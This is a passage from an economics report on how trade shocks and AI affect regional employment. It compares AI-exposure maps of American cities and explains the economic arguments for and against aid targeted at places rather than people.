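Barreto and colleagues applied the same method to other rich countries, studying trade and digital technology separately. The trade figures given here cover imports from Central and Eastern Europe as well as China, except for the United States, where the estimates come from Autor and colleagues. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of exposure by 2018, again in points of the initial working-age population.

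| | Manufacturing jobs | Other jobs | All jobs | When other jobs made up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.25 or −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | 2013 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 | From the start |
| Western Europe (nine countries, including Germany) | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 2015 |
| Canada | −0.4 | Slightly negative | Negative | Not by 2018 |

Barreto and colleagues give both figures for the American manufacturing loss, and the smaller one fits their total better. The American gain in overall employment is lower than the 2.1 points above because this comparison ends a year earlier, while the rebound was still under way.

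Exposed regions in Western Europe lost about one factory job in ten. The jobs that replaced them were mainly in public services and producer services, a category in which Barreto and colleagues include trade, transport, finance, law and computing. Hotels, restaurants and other consumer services hardly grew in response. The new jobs were also spread across high-wage and low-wage industries, so the decline in job quality that followed the American rebound was not inevitable.

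As in the United States, most of the people who took the new jobs were not those who had lost the old ones. Many came from Central and Eastern Europe after the early 2010s, when western countries lifted their last limits on workers from the new EU member states. Flows in and out of work mattered more in Europe than in America, and ageing mattered less. Part of that difference arises because the method assumes that everyone retires at 65. Many Europeans retire earlier, so the method counts some early retirees as out of work.

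The effect of import competition on jobs also depends on the rest of a country's trade. In Germany, Chinese goods mainly replaced imports from other low-wage countries, while Chinese firms bought German machinery. Earlier research cited by Barreto and colleagues found that trade with China and Eastern Europe created more manufacturing jobs in Germany than it destroyed once exports are counted. The one-point loss in the table is the effect of imports alone.

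Canada recovered least even though it lost the smallest share of its factory jobs, about one in 23. Barreto and colleagues suggest that local suppliers lost business when the factories shrank.

All of these figures measure jobs relative to the starting population, so they do not show whether employment rates in the European regions recovered. The American case is a reason not to assume that they did.

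### The cities that found new work

An average can hide places that did well and places that never recovered. Ahrend, Baertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient, bouncing back or trapped?*, traced 449 urban labour markets in Finland, France, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States between 1975 and 2023. Their index is based on jobs that shrinking industries had already shed, with extra weight on losses concentrated in a few industries. It differs from exposure measures, which identify places that might lose jobs.

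Barreto and colleagues find that employment or productivity fell in three quarters of the places, but more than half of all the places either held up or recovered within a decade. Places coped better if they had more higher education, a broader service sector and a younger population.

*The World's Rust Belts* (2023), by Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, also links recovery to education, across 1,993 cities in six countries. According to Barreto and colleagues' summary, cities where more workers had been to college at the outset were significantly more likely to recover from large losses of manufacturing, and their employment grew faster in the following decades. The recovery cannot have caused the higher education levels, which came before the losses. But cities with many graduates may also have had better transport, richer neighbours or a seat of government, so the comparison does not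 prove that adding graduates would have helped other cities recover.

Boston replaced its factories with medicine and biomedical research, and Pittsburgh eventually replaced steel with health care, robotics and software. Philadelphia, which also has major universities, struggled long after losing its industry. Autor and colleagues regard the successes as exceptions. They cite research on American metropolitan areas since 1980, which found that new health care jobs fell far short of making up for the drop in the employment rate caused by manufacturing job losses.

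Both international studies cover cities, so they provide little evidence about small mill towns far from a university. They also measure the recovery of places rather than of individual workers. If college graduates take nearly all the net new jobs, as they did in the exposed American zones, a city full of graduates could recover strongly without its former factory workers benefiting.

### Aid for the place or for its workers

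The best argument here for helping factory workers where they live is the evidence that they tend not to move. The exposed workers were even less likely to move than other people, and a job in a distant booming city does little for someone who will not move there.

Creating jobs in a place is a poor way to reach the workers already there. If aid created jobs in the pattern of the American rebound, only about one in seventeen of the new jobs outside manufacturing would go to someone who had switched from a local factory. Autor and colleagues expect aid to exposed places to benefit newcomers as well as existing workers, because young people and immigrants choose where to live partly by where the jobs are. An aided factory would presumably hire more former factory workers than a clinic would. Even so, a government that wants to help the people who were hit should count how many of them get jobs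 through its programme, as well as the total number of jobs.

The timing of the recovery supports the same conclusion. The new jobs came mostly more than a decade after the shock, and anyone who was 46 or older in 2000 was over 64 by the end of 2019. A policy that takes fifteen years to work does not help those workers. They needed income, retraining or a local job in the first few years, and aid that follows the person can be targeted at them directly.

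The young people whom the factories never hired would not qualify for a scheme open only to laid-off workers. Good local schools and colleges would reach them, and the comparisons between cities suggest that education also helps a place recover. Good schools and colleges take years to build up, however, so a government would have to invest before it knew which places would lose jobs.

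## Where would AI job losses fall, and how concentrated would they be?

Nobody knows yet which places will lose jobs to AI, so researchers have mapped where AI could do a large share of the work. On most of these maps, exposure to AI is spread far more evenly than exposure to Chinese imports was, though some towns have many workers who would struggle if they lost their jobs. Researchers have so far measured very little local job loss from the AI systems that followed ChatGPT.

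### From tasks to places

Many maps of AI exposure in the United States start from scores that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2024. They used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human reviewers and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, and the two sets of answers mostly agreed. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks judged to meet that threshold.

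*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives half weight to tasks that AI can help much with only if someone first builds extra software around the model. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. The model alone is enough for three, four need extra software, and the model cannot help much with the other three. The job's exposure is (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 50 percent.

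Researchers score a place by averaging the scores of the jobs people do there. *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology*, from the Tufts University research group Digital Planet, gives a worked example using the group's own blend of the Eloundou scores and two older sets. Chief executives score 0.63 and Abilene, Texas, has 50 of them, so together they contribute 31.5 to the city's total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by Abilene's 63,940 workers gives a score of 0.50.

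The AI maps use the shift-share calculation with occupations in place of industries. They rely on judgements about what a machine could do, whereas the China studies used data on imports that had already arrived.

Averaging also makes places look alike, because every town has teachers, nurses, shop assistants and clerks. Suppose 80 percent of jobs are the same everywhere, with an average score of 0.45. If the other 20 percent are farm jobs scoring 0.2, the town scores 0.40. If they are software jobs scoring 0.7, it scores 0.50. The software town's score is only a quarter higher than the farm town's, though their economies are very different.

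### What old scores do to the maps

The Eloundou scores reflect what AI models could do in 2023. Today's models are far more capable, and many work as agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision. A task that failed the test in 2023 might easily pass now, so the scores understate how much work AI could affect.

The scores also have a ceiling, so a model that halves the time a clerk spends on invoices gets the same mark as one that handles every invoice alone. That difference could decide whether the clerk keeps the job, and much of the progress since 2023 has been from the first kind of model toward the second.

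How the ranking of places changes depends on which tasks AI has learned to do since the maps were made. If they are mostly desk tasks, the gap in exposure between office cities and factory towns is wider than the maps show. If AI-driven robots become good at physical work, factory and warehouse towns will move up the ranking. The old maps may still show fairly well where office work is, but they are a poor guide to how much of it is at risk.

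The OECD's map uses an even older measure. Barreto and colleagues explain that it counts workers as highly exposed if ChatGPT 3.5, the model behind the original chatbot, could help with more than half of their occupation's tasks. The highly exposed share ranges from about 16 percent of workers in some regions to more than 70 percent in others. The range is wide partly because the map covers countries as different as Colombia and Norway, and partly because the cut-off separates similar occupations, such as one with 49 percent of its tasks exposed and one with 51 percent.

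### A flatter shock than Chinese imports

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues in *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) that AI is unlikely to repeat the China shock. EIG compares the workers and places most exposed to each.

EIG measured trade exposure by the growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. About 82 percent of American workers were in industries with no exposure. The most exposed 5 percent, about 6 million people, all worked in manufacturing industries where imports grew by at least 15 percentage points of output. In footwear, imports grew by 77 points.

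For AI, EIG used the Eloundou scores. Nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job disappears, so EIG tried several cut-offs. Less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could do at least 90 percent of the tasks, while 27 percent are in occupations where it could do at least half.

The AI and Chinese import shocks differ most in geography. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next forty had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure.

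The workers also differ in education and earnings. Most of those exposed to Chinese imports had no education beyond high school, and 6 percent had an advanced degree. In EIG's broadest group of AI-exposed workers, most have at least a bachelor's degree and 18 percent have an advanced one. About 43 percent of this AI-exposed group are in the top third of earners, compared with about a third of the trade-exposed workers. Americans have become better educated since the 1990s, but the education gap remains when EIG compares each group with the workforce of its own time.

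EIG thinks both differences will reduce the harm. Layoffs and business closures end about 30 million American jobs in an ordinary year, and local economies absorb most of these losses because they are small and scattered. Better-educated workers also recovered better from earlier shocks. Among manufacturing workers exposed to Chinese imports, the low-paid lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their initial earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing.

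### Four doubts about the flat map

Job losses can be spread evenly across places and still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese imports eliminate 1 percent of jobs in the average place and AI eliminates 10 percent, and that each place loses jobs in proportion to its exposure. The places most exposed to imports would lose 5.8 percent of their jobs, while those most exposed to AI would lose 12 percent, even though AI's effects are more evenly spread.

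EIG considers a version of this objection, in which AI quickly displaces many more people than expected, and replies that data centres take time to build and that central banks can do more about a national slump than a local one. Cutting interest rates helps when people everywhere are spending less, but it would do less for a bookkeeper whose work a machine now does for almost nothing. EIG also expects rapid growth to create demand for other kinds of workers, which may be right, but there is no precedent to check it against.

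Places with equal exposure to AI may not have equal job losses. An insurance company may handle claims for the whole country in one office park and could close it with a single decision. Dentists' receptionists are spread across many workplaces, and their employers will decide one by one whether to replace them. An exposure map can give both kinds of job the same score. If AI tends to remove jobs that companies have already gathered into large offices, losses will be more concentrated than exposure.

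The evidence on education is also more mixed than EIG suggests. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages after losing a job, compared with 3 percent for high-school dropouts, and a Swedish study in which better-educated workers lost less. In earlier shocks, graduates who lost an office job could look for another while office work was growing. If AI reduces demand for many kinds of office work at once, they could lose that option.

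A flat shock would also be hard to study, because comparisons between places would find small differences even if the national loss were large.

### Clerks in college towns

Exposure scores count a software developer with large savings and a school secretary with none in the same way. Manning and Aguirre set out to separate them by estimating each occupation's adaptive capacity, meaning how well its workers could cope with losing their job. Their index combines four things:

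- savings and investments, after subtracting unsecured debts and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses
- how similar the job's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- how dense the local labour markets are where people in the occupation work
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They put the four on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank 356 occupations covering 96 percent of American workers.

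Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above average on this index of capacity to adapt, such as marketing managers and web designers. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers, are in highly exposed occupations that score in the bottom quarter. They include 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 831,000 medical secretaries and administrative assistants. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

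Manning and Aguirre then calculated the share of workers who hold such jobs in each of 927 metropolitan areas and smaller towns. The share averages 3.9 percent and ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many clerks. Large cities have the most such workers in total because they are large.

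The differences between places are again small. Nine in ten areas fall between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. Even if all of these workers lost their jobs and never found new ones, an area at the top of that range would lose only about two more jobs per hundred than an area at the bottom.

The real differences are probably larger, because the index rates occupations rather than places. A secretary in Laramie gets the same score as one in Manhattan, who has far more employers within reach. The evidence Manning and Aguirre review suggests that having more employers nearby matters a lot. In Sweden, workers who lost their jobs in sparsely populated areas had substantially larger earnings losses than similar workers in dense ones. Their index also relies on studies of local layoffs, in which most other employers were still hiring, so it may overstate everyone's prospects if AI affects many related occupations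 at once.

### Why the lists of places differ

Two other rankings put very different places at the top. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) estimates job losses as well as exposure. Its central estimate is that AI puts 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs at risk, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. The share of jobs at risk is highest in technology centres such as San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco, and in smaller university towns and capitals such as Boulder, Ann Arbor and Tallahassee.

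The predictions depend heavily on assumptions. Digital Planet starts from records of the kinds of work people hand over to two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It assumes that AI already does 25 percent of the most automated tasks and scales the others to match. It then moves every task the same distance along an S-shaped curve, so that AI's share of a task rises from 1 percent today to 60 percent, or from 10 percent to 94 percent. It converts lost tasks into lost jobs using estimates of how employment changed in past decades as occupations gained and lost tasks, and lowers the estimated losses for physical jobs.

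The group chose both the 25 percent and the distance along the curve. Its methodology document says the distance has no fixed equivalent in years, although the main report presents the results as a projection for the next two to five years. The index also leaves out jobs that AI creates. The total is therefore best read as a scenario. The ranking of places is more useful, though it tends to give more weight to work that today's most enthusiastic users give to chatbots, such as programming.

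Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metropolitan areas using the jobs that employers advertise there. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change how people perform them. An area's score is the percentage of skills in its typical advert that AI could transform partly or fully. San Jose scores highest at 59, followed by Seattle and Washington. The average is 44, and the lowest scores are around 40. Adverts show the jobs employers want to fill now, which may differ from the jobs most local people already do.

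| Source | What it measures | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning and Aguirre | Share of workers in exposed jobs with low adaptive capacity | Laramie, Stillwater, Carson City, Springfield (Illinois) | San Jose, Seattle |
| Digital Planet | Predicted job losses as a share of local jobs | San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco | Kokomo (Indiana), Walla Walla (Washington state) |
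| Indeed Hiring Lab | Share of skills in local job adverts that AI could change | San Jose, Seattle, Washington, San Francisco | Homosassa Springs (Florida), Gettysburg |

San Jose is at the top of two lists and near the bottom of the third because its programmers are highly exposed but have savings and skills that other employers want. Huntsville, Alabama, a centre of aerospace engineering, is in Indeed's top ten, while Huntsville, Texas, a college town, has one of the highest shares of vulnerable clerks by Manning and Aguirre's measure.

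Hardship seems a better guide for aid than the number of jobs lost, because well-paid engineers with savings are less likely to need help. A government guided by hardship would look first at Laramie rather than San Jose, where more jobs would be lost.

Even the most pessimistic of these maps varies much less by region than the map of Chinese imports. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who leads the Tufts work, told Fortune (2026) that 14 knowledge-driven metros face 3.6 times the job loss of places that depend on traditional manufacturing, which compares the two ends of the scale. The highest job-loss rate in Digital Planet's state rankings, 11.3 percent in the District of Columbia, is a little under twice the national average.

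### What earlier automation did to regions

The measured effects of earlier waves of automation on local jobs differ by technology and country. Barreto and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Employment and wages fell more in commuting zones that were more exposed to robots. The job losses were mainly in manufacturing, with few in services.

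In Germany, robots also cut manufacturing jobs in exposed regions, but growth in services made up for the loss. Many factory workers moved to new roles inside the same firm, and the harm fell mostly on young people entering the labour market. Barreto and colleagues think vocational training and works councils may help explain why German workers adapted better. If so, the damage from a technology depends on a country's institutions as well as on how many tasks it can do.

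Barreto and colleagues also ran their own test, measuring each region's exposure to digital technology by matching its industries to worldwide patents in 40 digital technologies from 2012 to 2021. Between 2012 and 2017, employment in regions one standard deviation more exposed grew by an extra 0.4 percent of the initial working-age population in the United States and in twelve European countries, and by an extra 2.0 percent in Canada.

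Except in Germany, regions lost jobs where the new technology mostly affected routine manual work. People who lost those jobs largely dropped out of employment, while those who took the new jobs mostly came straight from education. The same generational turnover followed the China shock. Barreto and colleagues caution that their data do not capture recent AI, which may affect regions specialising in finance and computing differently.

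*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang 2025) comes closest to measuring the local effects of AI itself, though for the years before chatbots. Yueling Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, defined AI as five technologies used by businesses, which were machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition, and self-driving vehicles in warehouses and factories. A 2021 government survey recorded how many firms in each industry used them. Data processing had the highest use, but on average only 6 percent of its firms used each technology.

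Huang used this survey and each zone's mix of industries to calculate exposure for 722 commuting zones. To avoid mistaking local American conditions for effects of AI, Huang predicted exposure from adoption in the same industries in the European Union and from each zone's industries in 1990. From 2010 to 2021, the employment rate in a zone one standard deviation more exposed fell by 0.98 percentage points and the average wage by 2.3 percent, relative to other zones. The employment rate fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

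Two checks support the result. Zones that later adopted more AI had not been doing worse between 1980 and 2010, after Huang controlled for their other characteristics. The effect also remained when Huang left out the most exposed 1 percent of zones, which might include places like Silicon Valley. But the effect is large for technologies that so few firms used, and the European data cover only 27 industries, few enough that chance could produce the pattern. The estimate also shrinks and becomes only borderline significant when Huang uses the 1995 industry mix instead of the 1990 one.

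The losses fell on workers in manufacturing and low-skilled services, middle-skilled workers, and people under 26 or over 45. Most of them are not among the workers with the highest exposure scores. A high score can mean AI makes a worker more productive and valuable, so exposure may be a poor predictor of job loss.

Huang's estimates compare places, so they cannot show how many jobs AI removed nationally. In a model fitted to them, the effect of one more AI-using firm per thousand on the national employment rate ranges from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.15, depending on how much money AI saves firms.

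Huang's findings and those of Barreto and colleagues at the OECD could both be right about these years. The OECD researchers measure jobs relative to a region's original population, and that ratio can rise while the employment rate falls, as it did after the China shock. They also measure invention across a wide range of digital technologies, while Huang measures the use of a few.

### What the job figures show so far

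Most evidence on AI and jobs since ChatGPT is national or broken down by occupation, not place. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because employers hired fewer people. Finance and information companies together lost an average of 28,000 jobs a month in the first part of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026).

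Young workers seem to be affected first. In a Stanford study published in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations 19 percent below that of their peers. They attribute the gap largely to weaker hiring and call their results descriptive rather than causal. Tyler Atkinson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculated that even if the whole decline among young exposed workers had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

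Some of the decline may not be due to AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and exposed occupations may be especially sensitive to the economy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes this problem as a central concern in the research. The title of another paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), suggests the same problem.

Economy League's *Philadelphia’s Career Ladder Isn’t Disappearing* compares employment in professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, in Philadelphia and nine similar metropolitan areas. Between June 2022 and June 2026, jobs in the sector fell in seven of the nine, by between 2.9 percent in Atlanta and 10.3 percent in San Francisco, while Philadelphia gained 0.7 percent.

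San Francisco is near the top of both the Digital Planet and Indeed lists, so its large fall is consistent with AI removing jobs where exposure is highest. But June 2022 was five months before ChatGPT's release and came at the end of a technology hiring boom, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. In an October 2025 survey of employers in the Philadelphia region, 70 percent of those using generative AI said they needed the same number of workers as before.

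Indeed Hiring Lab found somewhat fewer job adverts overall in highly exposed areas but did not establish why. Total employment shows little sign of widespread local losses. Over the year to September 2026, it rose in six large metropolitan areas and fell in one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment up in 6 large metropolitan areas, down in 1*.

None of these figures separates AI's effect on a city's jobs from other causes. Weak hiring is also harder to see in local data than a factory closure, because nobody is laid off on a particular day. A graduate who would have started work in San Francisco may stay with their parents in Ohio, and would then be counted as out of work in a place where AI has had little effect.

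### Places that live on outsourced office work

Call centres could be the office equivalent of a furniture plant, because one employer may have thousands of people doing similar work in a single city. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines in the previous 62.

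The decline in call-centre jobs began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT's release. Since then, they have stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing. Only 10.8 percent of the workers who leave call-centre jobs move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

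The Philippines looks different. Its contact centres and related outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The two sources' figures are not directly comparable, because the Philippine one comes from the industry's own association, covers other back-office work and stops at 2025. The outsourcing industry as a whole once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028 but now expects 2.14 million at best. If growth slows, AI may not be the reason, because American proposals to bring call-centre work home could also discourage hiring.

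Some economists think AI could help places like Manila. Emma Harrington, of the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. If she is right, an American town might lose its call centre to AI while Manila gains jobs.

India's leading IT outsourcing companies, which write software for foreign clients, added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands a year earlier, according to *AI冲击亚洲外包产业* (黄, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper. Such a slowdown in hiring could hurt a city such as Bengaluru, where much of the industry is based, but these are company totals and do not show how employment has changed in any one city.

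## When does it make economic sense to aid a place?

Even if a government knew exactly where jobs would be lost, it would still have to decide whether to spend its money on those places or on the people in them. Urban economists long answered with the slogan "Help poor people, not poor places", as Gaubert, Kline and colleagues (2021) recall in *Place-Based Redistribution*. The argument for the slogan starts with what happens to aid when people can move.

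### If everyone can move

Kline and Moretti (2013), in *People, Places and Public Policy*, work through the problem with a model of two cities. How well off a worker is in a city depends on five things:

well-being = wage − rent + amenities − tax + personal attachment to the city

The government could pay part of the wage bill of every employer in one city and cover the cost with an equal tax on every worker in the country. Employers compete for workers, so the subsidy would end up in people's pay. The higher pay would attract newcomers, who would push up rents.

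Suppose the subsidised place is a town with 1 percent of the country's workers, and the subsidy adds $1,000 a year to each worker's pay there. Suppose also that nobody has any personal attachment to a place, and that rents start out equal and respond to population in the same way everywhere. People then keep arriving until the town is no better to live in than anywhere else, and the model gives these results:

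- Rent in the town rises by $990, so its workers keep $10 of their raise.
- Rent elsewhere falls by $10, because some people have left.
- Every worker in the country pays $10 in tax.

Workers inside and outside the town end up no better or worse off. The town's landlords gain $990 per home, at the expense of landlords everywhere else. Residents who own their homes share in that gain, but many people in poor urban areas rent.

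If people care a lot about living near their family, few of them move for a subsidy, so rents hardly rise and residents keep most of the money. The waste comes from those who do move. Ignoring rents, someone who needed $900 to leave home gains only $100 by moving for a $1,000 subsidy, but taxpayers still pay $1,000. Kline and Moretti call it somewhat ironic that the most efficient subsidy in their model attracts nobody and so creates no jobs. Everyone in the model already has work, so each job that appears in one city disappears from the other. The number of jobs created, which most programmes advertise, is therefore a poor measure of whether anyone is better off.

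Kline and Moretti suggest aiding places with many vacant homes, because rents rise less there. They also suggest rules that discourage people from moving in for the money, such as paying only for workers who have lived in the area for five years. Public investment avoids some of the waste from such moves, because an uncrowded park costs no more when newcomers use it, though landlords may still collect part of its value.

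The arguments for aid all start by rejecting something in this model, which has no spillovers, no unemployment and no differences in skill.

### When moving a plant helps the country

A firm choosing a site ignores what its arrival does for the firms already there. If those firms become more productive, the government may have a reason to influence the choice. But the firm would have brought some of the same benefit to the place it did not choose.

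Suppose a subsidy leads a plant to move between two towns, each with 20,000 other workers. In the first row below, the plant raises the productivity of every other worker in its town by $150 a year, whichever town it is in. In the second, the gain is $240 per worker in the new town, perhaps because firms there can use the plant's suppliers.

| Spillovers | New town gains | Old town loses | Country gains |
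|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | Nothing |
| Unequal | $4.8 million | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |

If the spillovers are equal, the country has paid to move a benefit without increasing it. If the new town has the larger spillover, the country gains, provided the move costs less than $1.8 million a year. If the old town has the larger spillover, the country loses $1.8 million. Glaeser and Gottlieb (2008), in *The Economics of Place-Making Policies*, conclude that until economists understand these differences better, any such policy "is as likely to reduce as to increase welfare".

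Kline and Moretti found that in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2000, a 1 percent rise in the density of factory jobs raised productivity by about the same percentage in dense counties as in sparse ones. They inferred that moving factories between the two brings the country no net gain.

Fajgelbaum and Gaubert (2025), in *Place-Based Policies: Lessons from Theory*, dispute that inference. In their model, the spillover from one more worker is worth the percentage effect times the local wage, so the same percentage is worth more where wages are higher. If the effect is 5 percent, a worker who joins a town where the wage is $80,000 adds $4,000 a year to the output of others, while the same worker in a $40,000 town adds $2,000. The country would therefore gain by moving people towards the richer town, the opposite of what most place-based policies try to do. Fajgelbaum and Gaubert argue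 that earlier studies missed this because they assumed that the government transfers no money between regions.

If the percentage effect is the same everywhere, governments do not need to single out rich cities for subsidies. They can subsidise wages at the same rate across the country, funded by an equal tax per head. This pays more dollars where wages are higher, so it draws people there.

Spillovers can justify aid to a low-wage place under any of these conditions:

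- The percentage effect is much larger there. With the wages above, it would have to be more than twice as large.
- Crowding in the rich city, through traffic or crime, costs more than the productivity that density brings.
- Skilled workers make less skilled ones better off, and the poor place has few of them.

Any of these could hold for a particular region, but researchers still have few reliable estimates. If the spillover comes from having workers close together, the best aid is a hiring subsidy, and paying for buildings is an indirect substitute.

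A more ambitious version of the argument, the "big push", holds that if spillovers are strong enough, the same town could settle as either a thriving cluster or a backwater, and temporary aid could shift it permanently from one to the other. In principle, an announcement alone might shift it if enough people believed it and moved. Economists do not know which towns are near such a tipping point, or whether many towns have one. Kline and Moretti cite research showing that the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned fairly quickly to their earlier trend after 1945, which suggests that even enormous shocks do not always change a city's path. The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams are the usual American test of the idea.

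### More new workers where more people are jobless

Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018) reviewed the arguments for place-based policy in *Jobs for the Heartland* and put little faith in spillovers. They thought the best case was that the same subsidy does more in some places than in others, so a government should spend more on jobs where the spending brings more people into work.

The case for aiding a place rests partly on what joblessness costs other people. Austin and colleagues estimated that American men aged 25 to 54 who were out of work received about $4,900 a year more in public payments than men in low-income jobs and paid about $800 less in tax. Some were too ill to work and would have received disability payments anyway, so the calculation leaves out half of the disability payments. The remaining public cost is about $4,000 a year, or 21 percent of a low-income worker's earnings.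 Adding a rough allowance for support from parents and other relatives brings the total to $6,900, or 36 percent.

The other estimate is of how strongly employment responds to pay. Austin and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in wages at the lower end raises the employment rate by about 0.5 percent in Wyoming, where few men were out of work in 1980, and by about 2.6 percent in West Virginia, where many were.

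Suppose two regions respond like these two states, and each has 10,000 people in jobs paying $19,000 a year. The government tops up each of those wages by 10 percent, or $1,900.

| | Tight region | Slack region |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people in work | 50 | 260 |
| Total subsidy | $19.10 million | $19.49 million |
| Benefits saved and taxes gained | $0.20 million | $1.04 million |
| Net public cost | $18.90 million | $18.45 million |
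| Net cost per extra worker | $378,000 | $71,000 |

The subsidy brings five times as many people into work in the slack region and costs the public slightly less. It falls far short of paying for itself in either region, because $19 million in each goes to people who already had jobs. These workers are low-paid, and they still benefit from the money. *Evaluating economic policies with geographic MVPFs* (Darling, 2024) discusses a measure that takes this into account, the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients for each dollar of net public cost. Counting only the benefit to people already in work, the subsidy delivers about $1.01 per dollar in the tight region and $1.03 in the slack one, so the slack region's advantage on this measure is small.

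A more targeted subsidy would widen the gap. If it reached only people who would otherwise be jobless, it would cost $1,900 and save the public about $4,000 for each person. Officials can't identify exactly those people, but paying only for new hires, or for people who have been out of work for a year, would come closer than a top-up for everyone.

The estimates are fragile. When Austin and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between states, the responses became 2.0 percent in Wyoming and 4.8 percent in West Virginia. The net cost per extra worker would then be about $93,000 and $37,000, so aid would still cost less per worker in West Virginia, but by a much smaller margin. Most of their other tests also suggest larger responses where more people are out of work. Chinese imports raised joblessness more in the tenth of commuting zones where the share of men out of work had been highest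 in 1990. Military spending seemed to reduce joblessness more in high-joblessness states, but the difference was clear only in the first year. All of these tests use changes in demand for workers, and a subsidy might have a different effect.

The calculation also leaves out migration, rents and any fall in wages that lets employers keep part of the subsidy, all of which would reduce the benefit. Poor health would reduce it too, since about 30 percent of the men out of work reported at least ten days of bad physical health in the past month.

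The ideal subsidy also depends on how much more an extra dollar is worth to the poorest people than to others. For West Virginia, Austin and colleagues calculate a subsidy of 14 percent of wages if the difference is small. If the difference is large, the subsidy falls below 5 percent, because the money does more good as support for people with no job.

This kind of aid doesn't have to bring new money into a region. Housing vouchers and food stamps shrink as recipients earn more, which works like a tax on their wages. Austin and colleagues suggest lowering that hidden tax from 30 to 20 percent in places where employment responds strongly. If the government pays for this by trimming local benefits that discourage work, people elsewhere have little reason to move in, and rents should not rise.

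Kline and Moretti give another reason why slack places may have too few jobs. Recruiting and training workers costs money, and employers gain less from each hire where workers are less productive. If hiring costs are too high, firms advertise too few jobs, especially in less productive cities. In their model, this justifies larger hiring subsidies in those cities, even if workers can move freely between cities. They consider it a research priority to find out whether these hiring problems exist and are worse in some places.

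The size of the target area also matters. Bartik (2024) contrasts Fresno County, California, where 71 percent of people aged 25 to 54 have jobs, with San Francisco County, where 85 percent do. Gaps within a county can be larger. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, the rate is 82 percent, but in one district just north of downtown Kalamazoo it is 52 percent. A factory in that district would not necessarily help its residents, because most people work outside their own neighbourhood (Bartik 2020). It makes more sense to target job creation at a whole commuting area and help residents of the poorest districts reach the jobs.

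### Where people live as a sign of need

Aid to a poor place can also share income more fairly, even if it creates no jobs. But governments already do this through taxes and benefits, which are based directly on income.

Income is an imperfect guide to need, though. A surgeon who works one day a week may earn the same as a cleaner who works five. If the government pays generous benefits to everyone on low earnings, some people who could earn more will work less to qualify. Gaubert, Kline and colleagues therefore ask whether the government can learn something from people's addresses that it can't learn from their tax returns. Suppose people with high earning power would dislike living in a certain district whatever their income. Few of them would move there to collect a grant, so a grant to its residents would reach mostly people with low earning power. Aid to the district would then improve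 on even the best-designed income taxes alone.

The conclusion depends on why poor people live where they do:

- **Different tastes.** If skilled people simply prefer other places, the argument for aid to the poor place is strong.
- **Different pay.** If skilled people live elsewhere because they earn far more there, attracting them to the poor place wastes their skills. The best transfer could then go in either direction, depending on how many would move.
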